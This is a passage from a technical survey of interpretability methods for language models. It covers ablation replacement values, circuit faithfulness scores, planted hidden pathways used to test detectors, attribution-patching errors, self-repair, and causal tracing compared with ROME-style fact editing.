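The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Their conclusions also held when they used means instead of zeros. One likely reason is that they compared ablations of the same kind, so some of the damage from the replacement values cancelled out. But zeros and means are both constants that can be unnatural in the same way, so the agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

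### Scores that favour the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues asked whether faithfulness scores at least rank two circuits correctly. They started from published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, including the name task and Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. They then made alternative circuits of the same size by replacing anywhere from a single part to 75% of each published circuit with parts from outside it.

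Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score F is the negative KL divergence between the intact model's output and the circuit's output when zeros, means or resampled values replace the activations outside the circuit. The reference score Q is the share of answers on which the circuit matches the intact model or, for Greater-Than, gives a year later than the one in the prompt. Q is measured on separate prompts, always with resampled values. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

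| Circuits compared | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, two altered circuits | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Greater-Than, published and altered | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Name task, two altered circuits | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Name task, published and altered | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |

Zeros do much worse than means on Greater-Than but far better in comparisons with the published name circuit, so neither constant is always safer. The errors can also be large. When zeros misranked two altered Greater-Than circuits, the circuit with the higher F had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

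*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation as a test of a single circuit and considers the loss of faithfulness "not so bad". Unnatural replacement values should harm a circuit much more often than they help it, so a circuit that works despite them has passed a demanding test. This defence doesn't extend to comparisons between circuits, because the circuit that loses more performance may simply be more sensitive to unnatural values.

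The yardstick, Q, is itself a resampling test, which partly explains resampling's low error rates. The table therefore measures how often zero and mean ablation disagree with resampling, not how often each is wrong about the model's mechanism. Q has some independent support on the name task, where the published circuit scores 99% and circuits with 75% of their parts swapped average 48%. On the documentation task, however, the published circuit matches only 34% of the model's answers, and Q doesn't establish whether that circuit is poor or resampling disrupts it.

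Even under resampling, F and Q rank some pairs differently, because F measures whole probability distributions and Q only counts answers. Across the four tasks, the median loss of Q in misranked pairs was 1 point under resampling, which is 3 answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. With zeros as the replacement value, the median loss was 14 points, too large to attribute to such near-ties.

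To find the cause, Geng and colleagues chose 100 errors that persisted on new prompts, half of them from the pretrained-model tasks. All came from circuits that automated search methods had found. For each pair of circuits, they restored some of the intact model's signals in place of the replacement values, leaving the circuits and all other replacements unchanged. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals per pair, and a selection counted only if it reversed the error on one set of prompts and then on another. They found such a selection for 96 of the 100 errors, including 49 of the 50 from pretrained-model tasks. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

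Since only the surrounding signals changed, they must have contributed to the wrong ranking. But Geng and colleagues restored signals only in misranked pairs, so the result doesn't show how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit can't compute on its own, so Geng and colleagues treat restoration as a diagnostic and not as a better score.

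Restoration worked for 49 of the 50 errors under resampling, about the same rate as for means and zeros. Values from real prompts can therefore cause the same problem as artificial constants.

### Harmless and harmful departures from natural activations

A standard argument for taking replacement values from other prompts is that each component then receives a value it would really produce. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites this argument for its choice of patching. The argument holds for each component separately but not for the combination. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer often almost determine a neuron's value, so nearly any edit to that neuron creates a combination that no input would produce.

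Grant and colleagues prove a geometric version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and DAS produced measurable departures from natural activations in language models.

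If nearly every edit is off-distribution, being off-distribution isn't enough to discredit a result. Grant and colleagues therefore separate harmless departures from harmful ones. A departure v is harmless to a claim about a layer's output if adding it leaves that output unchanged, so that W(h + v) = Wh for a weight matrix W. A departure is also harmless if it changes the size of a value but not its sign, and later layers depend only on the sign.

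A harmful departure activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a small network has three hidden units and classifies an input as A if the sum of their activations is positive. Inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, while inputs from class B activate none. When a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average activations to the activations of two class B inputs, the network classifies both as A.

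For one input, the hidden values become (0.25, 0, 0), the same as for a natural class A input. For the other, they become (0, 0, 0.5), so the answer comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. The intervention succeeds for both inputs, but only the first case uses the network's ordinary mechanism.

A departure may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. After the edit that activates the third unit, the network switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75. With the example's natural inputs, it switches only above 1.25. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would see no difference.

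Whether a departure from natural activations is harmful depends on the claim, since a hidden pathway undermines claims about how the model normally works but not necessarily claims about what can control its output. To partly address harmful departures, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. But the penalty also shrinks harmless departures, and Grant and colleagues offer no general way to distinguish them from harmful ones.

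### Testing detectors on planted pathways

Nobody knows which successful interventions on an ordinary language model use the wrong pathway, so there is nothing to check a detector against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly larger than the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u activates it.

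The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" for nouns such as "king". Liu and Chen ran 1.4 million interventions, including whole-state patches, mean differences and DAS. After each successful intervention, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

Distance from natural activations at the edited site did not identify these cases. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway often left activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activations is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

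Their alternative runs natural prompts with the same answer and records the range of values for each MLP neuron in the layers after the edit. It then repeats the intervention with each of these neurons clamped to its range. The score is the loss in the answer's logit margin, divided by the model's median margin on natural prompts. If the decision depended on neurons outside their usual ranges, clamping removes much of the margin.

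| Type of planted pathway | AUROC of the clamping test |
|---|---|
| New units, silent on natural prompts | 0.83–1.00 |
| Extra input to one existing neuron | 0.87–0.99 |
| Extra input spread over 64 neurons | 0.82–0.96 |
| Extra input spread over 128 neurons, each kept in range | 0.39–0.94 |

The high scores in the first three rows follow partly from how a wrong-mechanism success is defined. Clamping the new units to their natural range means setting them to zero, which is almost the same operation the definition uses. Liu and Chen call these three types a sanity check.

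The last row is the harder case because only the combination of values is unnatural. There, the test scored 0.94 for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, but at most 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones raised the score to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but the score on pronouns in Qwen was still 0.48.

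Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the altered models. On the pronoun task, with the three more visible types of pathway, 81–100% of DAS's successes ran mostly through planted units. This supports the concern that Makelov and colleagues raised about dormant pathways, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models contain them. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that ran mostly through planted units from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded on 87–89% of examples.

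The clamping test found few suspect successes in unmodified models. A score above 1 means that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin, and at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions scored that high in any model and task. The main exception was a form of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions, applied to the final token in Qwen2.5-7B. With one principal component excluded, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement and 10 of its 71 on pronouns scored above 1. None of the 2,232 comparable successes in Pythia-6.9B did.

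The Qwen cases remain only suspected, because no planted switch exists to confirm them and later layers may compensate for the clamp in ways that distort the score. The low rates elsewhere are also limited evidence, because on planted pathways the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes when all neurons stayed in range, compared with 80–94% when single neurons left their ranges. Liu and Chen did not test zero or mean ablation, so their results don't show that those edits rarely activate hidden pathways.

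### Training the replacement value

Another approach is to look for the replacement value that does the least damage. Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces component A with the constant

a* = argmin_a E[L(M_a(x), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M_a(x) is its output with A fixed at a, L is a loss such as KL divergence, and E is the average over the task's inputs. Like zeros, means and resampled values, a* contains no information about the particular input, but it comes from gradient descent, usually started at the mean.

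No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower expected loss than the best constant. Resampling's expected loss, for example, is an average of the losses from many constants, and the best constant can't be worse than that average. In the toy network, the best constants are 10 for A, 0 for B and either 3 or −3 for C. They give losses of 1, 4 and 0, avoiding both the huge effect of zeroing A and the false importance that the mean gives to C.

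The guarantee also lets researchers measure spoofing, which is damage caused by the inserted value rather than by the removal of information. Zero and optimal ablation remove the same information, so any extra damage under zero ablation must come from the inserted zero. On the name task, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of its loss under resampling and 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation. For half of the components, at least 89% of the apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore spoofing. Optimal ablation also had the highest rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, at 0.91.

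The choice of replacement value also affects conclusions about circuits. With the other replacement values, automated search found circuits for the name task that were smaller than the published one and had 84–85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson infer that spoofing had made the published circuit look worse than it was. The gap might also have narrowed because the trained constants compensate for parts that the published circuit lacks.

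The main drawback of the best constants is the computation they require. Zeros need no preparation and means need one pass over the data, but the best constants depend on which other parts the researcher removes. Li and Janson represent GPT-2 small with 32,491 connections, and a search that removes them one at a time would have to retrain the constants at each step. They call this intractable and instead train the constants and the choice of connections together, which rules out two widely used search methods.

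Optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing. If a component always gives later layers a definite signal, there may be no neutral value to insert. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant may also activate a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Liu and Chen's results give reason for caution, because gradient descent readily found the pathways they had planted. A constant can do less than a DAS patch because it can't carry over the answer from the source input, but it can still shift every output in a helpful direction.

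### Which conflicts identify the fault

If zero ablation of a component does more damage than optimal ablation, the replacement value caused some of that damage. The activations may still have been on-distribution, because spoofing also includes natural values that belong to a different input, as in the two-input classifier. A researcher could test for unnatural activations by repeating the ablation with later neurons clamped to their natural ranges. If most of the damage disappeared, unnatural activity in those neurons would be the likely cause. If little changed, the activations could still be an unnatural combination of values that are each within their natural range.

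Liu and Chen's planted pathways are the clearest off-distribution faults here, because switching the pathway off reverses the answer and natural prompts never activate it. The restoration experiment provides nearly as strong evidence that the replacement signals contributed to the selected errors. But restoration worked equally well on errors under resampling, so the fault it identifies is a mismatch between the circuit and its surroundings, which zeros, means and real activations can all produce.

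The other conflicts only suggest an off-distribution fault. A circuit that works with values from other prompts but fails with means may fail because the means create unnatural activations, or it may have relied on information that those prompts shared with the original. The 53.4% error rate on Greater-Than is strong evidence that zeros and resampling give high scores to different circuits, but the standard used to judge them favours resampling by design. To test the suspected components in Qwen2.5-7B, researchers would still need a way to switch off the suspected pathway without disturbing the rest of the model.

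## Direct, gradient and ablation estimates that do not match

Researchers can estimate a component's importance from what it adds directly to the answer's logit, from a gradient, or from the measured effect of ablating it. These estimates often differ even for the same component, prompt and replacement value, either because the output responds nonlinearly to the edit (curvature) or because later layers compensate for the missing component (self-repair).

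### Three estimates for one component

Let a be the component's output on a prompt, a′ the replacement, and δ = a′ − a. Let M(a) be the logit of the right answer when the component outputs a. The three estimates of how the replacement changes this logit are:

- **Direct effect:** w·δ, where w converts the residual stream into the answer's logit, with the final normalisation held at its original scale.
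- **Gradient estimate:** ∇M(a)·δ, which researchers call attribution patching.
- **Ablation effect:** M(a + δ) − M(a), which requires running the model again with the replacement.

The direct effect leaves out the component's influence on later components. The gradient and ablation estimates both include it, but the gradient estimate extrapolates from a tiny change, while ablation makes the full change.

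Suppose a component adds c to the answer's logit and later components together add g(c), so M = c + g(c). On this prompt c is 2, and the researcher replaces it with 0.

| What later components add, g(c) | Direct effect | Gradient estimate | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −0.7c (constant cancellation) | −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| max(0, 1.5 − c) (a backup) | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
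| −c²/4 (curved cancellation) | −2 | 0 | −1 |

A gap between the gradient estimate and the ablation effect proves that M is curved, unless the gap is numerical error. A gap between the direct and ablation effects shows that something after the component responded to its removal. That response could be self-repair, but many components matter mainly because later ones use their output, and these have a direct effect close to zero and a large ablation effect.

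### When the gradient misses a large change

Nanda proposed the gradient estimate in *Attribution Patching* because it covers every component at once with two forward passes and one backward pass. Patching each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take roughly 30,000 times as much computation. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as a head's output, and bad for a whole residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidates, then testing them by real patching. This catches unimportant components with high scores, but it misses important ones with low scores because they are never patched.

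Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for such missed components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One cause was saturated attention. When only one key changes, the attention softmax reduces to a sigmoid, which is nearly flat at both ends. At a score of 6, the attention weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score to −6, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.03, but it actually falls by 0.995. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

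Normalisation can saturate in the same way. Dividing the vector (10, 1) by its length gives a first coordinate of 0.995. Replacing the 10 with 0 lowers this to 0, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.01.

The other cause was cancellation. Suppose a component's direct effect is −2 and its effect through later layers is +1.8, for a total of −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is −0.02, a tenth of its true size. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates. Of the three neurons they highlight as the worst misses, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect effects.

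*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors in gradient estimates of patching effects on 14 combinations of model and task, in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest patching effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated names fell from 7th place to 27th because the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

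They split the error into a second-order term and a remainder:

M(a + δ) − M(a) − ∇M(a)·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of all the computation between the component and the output. In the last row of the toy example, H is −½ and δ is −2, so the second-order term is −1, which is exactly the missing amount. In the backup row, the term is 0 because the backup's response is flat at the original activation, so this correction would miss that response.

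Adding the term reduced the error for 13 of the 14 combinations. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the edit was too large for one correction, and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the edit into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. On the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 20% to 8% with one step and to 3.5% with five.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the downstream network, because the curvature of a neuron's own activation function barely correlated with the curvature of the whole path. But they scored outputs by log-probability, which adds curvature that a logit difference would avoid. They also did not separately test queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues found saturation.

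Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the five-step correction and a method that averages gradients along the path both left an error of about 41%. With enough steps, both methods should reproduce the measured effect of a smooth change. Either ten backward passes were too few, or the estimates and the measurements differed in some other way.

### When later layers compensate

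In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of ablating a layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model was smaller than the layer's direct effect for most layers and prompts. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced each layer's output with values from 15 other prompts. One might expect the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a component removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later components that depend on it.

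Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally push down the model's top answer, also pushed it down less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the general cause of self-repair.

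Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the answer's logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

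Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of it came from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so dividing by its length leaves the other contributions larger. If S is the scale before ablation and S′ the scale after it, then for a head in the last layer with no component after it

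Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·Δdirect

If the logit is 15, the head's direct contribution is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component compensates for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme ratios at 0% and 100%.

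Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a few neurons in the last MLP layer that normally oppose the head's signal and do so less when the head is ablated. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

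### Opposition that exists before ablation

Late components may switch on when a signal disappears, like the backup in the toy example, or oppose the signal all along, like the constant cancellation. A single ablation can't distinguish these cases, so *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) changed the signal gradually. Four language models were given pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict.

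They set these neurons to λ = 1 (the original value), λ = −1 (the value from the opposite statement) and points between and beyond. At each setting, they measured how much a later component r supported the verdict. Between −1 and 1, the results fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A negative γ_r means the component supports the verdict more as the main signal weakens. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ±½, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this test shows a smooth response but can't rule out other smooth curves.

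If compensation is this close to linear, a gradient at the original activation should already include most of it. The gradient and ablation estimates would then roughly agree, and the direct effect would be the misleading one. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives evidence that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token in ordinary runs, which supports the idea that the opposition is present without ablation.

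Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They chose later directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the straight line no longer fits beyond λ = −1. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't refute the earlier 30%, which is a share of the head's direct effect and was measured on different text.

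### Interactions that grow with distance

The measured effect also depends on the state of the rest of the network. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the name task in GPT-2 small, with corrupted prompts in which no name repeats. Head L9H9 helps copy the right name to the output. Restoring its clean output in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by the first test but twelfth by the second.

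They call the difference, 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it. With δ_M for the change in the head's output and δ_B for the change in the rest of the residual stream,

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation across the four combinations of clean and corrupted values. The interaction is zero if that computation is linear, however strongly later layers oppose the head. Otherwise its upper limit grows with both distances. When clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the two tests ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium.

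This may explain why Ahmad and colleagues, whose statement pairs were very similar, saw nearly linear compensation. It also makes circuit benchmarks built from hand-written programs too easy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction in 99 of 129 programs that other researchers had compiled into transformers.

A negative interaction doesn't show which components compensate. Earlier researchers had labelled several heads in this circuit as backups for the heads that copy names. Ablating the copying heads changed the backup's own effect by at most 0.02 for three of the four backups that behave most like them. The same ablation raised the effect of another backup, L10H2, from 0.05 to 0.31.

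The effects of single heads are also not additive. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The remaining heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

### Shrinking the step and freezing later layers

To test for curvature, a researcher can replace a with a + tδ for smaller and smaller t and divide each measured change by t. If M is linear, the result is the same for every t. If M is curved but smooth, the result approaches the gradient estimate as t shrinks. To test for self-repair, the researcher repeats the full ablation with all later components and the normalisation scale frozen at their original values. Only the direct effect remains. In the toy example, the tests give these results:

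| Later components | Full step | Half step, divided by 0.5 | Tenth of a step, divided by 0.1 | Full step, later components frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cancellation | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2 |
| Backup | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Curved cancellation | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −2 |

Neither test is enough alone. Freezing the later components gives −2 in every row because it removes both their compensation and their curvature. Shrinking the step distinguishes opposition that was always there from a backup that starts only after a large loss. Both faults can occur together, as in the last row.

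Later components were compensating if freezing makes the loss larger, and passing on the component's signal if it makes the loss smaller. A researcher can then unfreeze the normalisation alone, as Rushing and Nanda did, to measure its share. Path patching, in which a patch reaches only one chosen later component, narrows down the source further. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends it for telling whether a component acts through a second one or acts directly while the second boosts or cancels its signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

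These tests would help with a mismatch in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. *reward-lens* compares direct contributions with patching effects for 64 attention and MLP layers in each of two reward models. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one and −0.03 in the other. Each average covers only three pairs of responses, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, so the values are rough.

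On the helpfulness pair in the first model, the last MLP had the largest direct contribution, 5.60 reward units, but late MLPs had almost no patching effect. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31, which is unsurprising because every later layer builds on the first one. Only normalisation and the reward score come after the last MLP, so the paper's explanation for the late MLPs, that parallel paths compensate, can't apply to it. Normalisation may have offset the change, or the MLP may have contributed a similar amount to both responses, so that swapping its output changed little. Freezing the normalisation and computing the direct effect of the swap, w·δ, would distinguish between these two explanations.

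## Causal tracing and model editing that point to different layers

To change a fact in a language model, researchers often patch activations to find the layer where the model recalls the fact, then rewrite that layer's weights. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer identified by patching is almost useless for predicting where an edit will succeed.

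### Restoring a fact with one activation

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, instead of changing its words. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise is added to "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer identify the subject. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores one activation to its clean value, and the resulting rise in the answer's probability is that activation's indirect effect.

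Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also restored early activations while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. The early activations then lost their effect, but not when the researchers held attention fixed instead. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

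### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix, W, in one MLP. They treat W as a memory that converts a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value Wk, which carries facts about it. ROME takes k from the MLP's hidden layer at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 random preceding texts. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer when the MLP outputs it. Finally, it changes W so that k produces v:

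Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C, which is estimated from ordinary text, measures how large other keys tend to be in each direction. Dividing by C concentrates the change in directions where other keys tend to be small. For example, suppose k = (1, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The key (1, 0) then receives 10% of the change made for k, compared with 50% if C were the identity matrix.

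After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases on one standard test. For this success to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts, edits at other layers would have to work less well.

### Comparing tracing with edit success

Hase and colleagues made that comparison for each of 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly. They used ROME to replace each fact with a falsehood, editing one of nine layers at a time. For each fact and layer, they recorded a tracing effect and a rewrite score. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five adjacent MLP layers. The rewrite score was the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

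At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% must come from low scores at the last layer. Scores varied little among the other layers, which left little for tracing to predict.

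Further experiments left more room. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, on five editing problems:

| Editing problem | Prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Ordinary | Make a false answer more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Ordinary | Make the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run |
| Fact Erasure | Ordinary | Make the right answer less likely |
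| Fact Amplification | Ordinary | Make the right answer more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make the right answer more likely |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The results were similar with another dataset, another model, other measures of success, and zero ablation in place of tracing.

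Fact Forcing, which copies the conditions of causal tracing most closely, was a partial exception. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% of additional variance, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. Hase and colleagues attribute this increase to the noisy prompt, since changing the target or the direction of the edit had little effect. The relationship is statistically clear but too weak to be useful in practice, and someone editing a model would still do better to ignore tracing and always pick an early-to-middle layer.

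Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, support this advice. In three models, they compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at one fixed layer. The fixed layer usually did nearly as well. The largest gaps were on a dataset of biographies, where GPT-2 XL's rewrite accuracy was 89.0% with the best layer for each fact, 82.6% with the best fixed layer and 68.9% with a layer chosen by tracing. The first two choices had an advantage over tracing because they were made using the test facts themselves, but Datta and colleagues also developed a method that found better layers than tracing without any trial edits. It uses gradients for both the old fact and the new one, whereas tracing doesn't use the new fact.

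The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which tracing locates the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. Since an edit is meant to work for all wordings, it's unclear which layer a researcher should choose. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to select six adjacent layers to edit, and reports that the tracing peak in one model, Qwen3, moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

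Some results are more favourable to tracing. On Gemma3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95.2% reliability when editing traced layers and 94.8% when editing the last three. The advantage was larger on one measure of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9). *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at sites with larger tracing effects. However, the two sites in its audio comparison used the same layers and differed only in the word, while those in its text comparison differed in both word and layers. The result is therefore better evidence that tracing can pick the right word than that it can pick the right layer.

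### Three methods that agree

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, provide a more direct test of what agreement between methods is worth. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and located factual recall in three ways:

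- causal tracing
- the gradient of the answer's log-probability, multiplied by the MLP output
- knockout, meaning zero ablation of ten adjacent MLP outputs

They then edited four adjacent layers at a time, moving this window through the network, and measured how well the edits worked at each position. The edits used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. The table gives rank correlations across layers, all at the subject's last token.

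| Comparison | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and gradient | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and edit success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The first three methods agreed slightly better in Dream, where tracing predicted edit success poorly. A researcher who trusted tracing for editing because the methods agreed would have trusted it more in the model where it worked worse.

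The agreement is still good evidence about recall, but it is weaker than three independent results would be, because all three methods measure how the same MLP outputs affect the probability of the same answers. Park and Jo also averaged the gradient scores over ten-layer windows to match the other two methods. Neighbouring windows share nine layers, which smooths the curves and makes high correlations more likely.

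The 0.33 also needs careful interpretation, because a rank correlation gives small differences between layers as much weight as large ones. In Dream, localisation scores fall after the early-to-middle layers, but edits continue to work over a much broader range of layers and differ little in success across it. Dream's best editing window, layers 4–7, is still in the early-to-middle region where the model recalls facts. Someone who used tracing to choose a layer to edit would probably have chosen a good one, but wouldn't have learned that editing many other layers also works.

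In a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, the tracing and editing results conflict in a way that a plateau can't explain. Tracing had its largest effect at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded only 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

### What the mismatch counts against

One reading of these results is that locality is false and facts aren't stored in any particular layer. The other is that where the model recalls a fact and where an edit can change it are different quantities, so the methods don't contradict each other. Hase and colleagues favour the second reading, and summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

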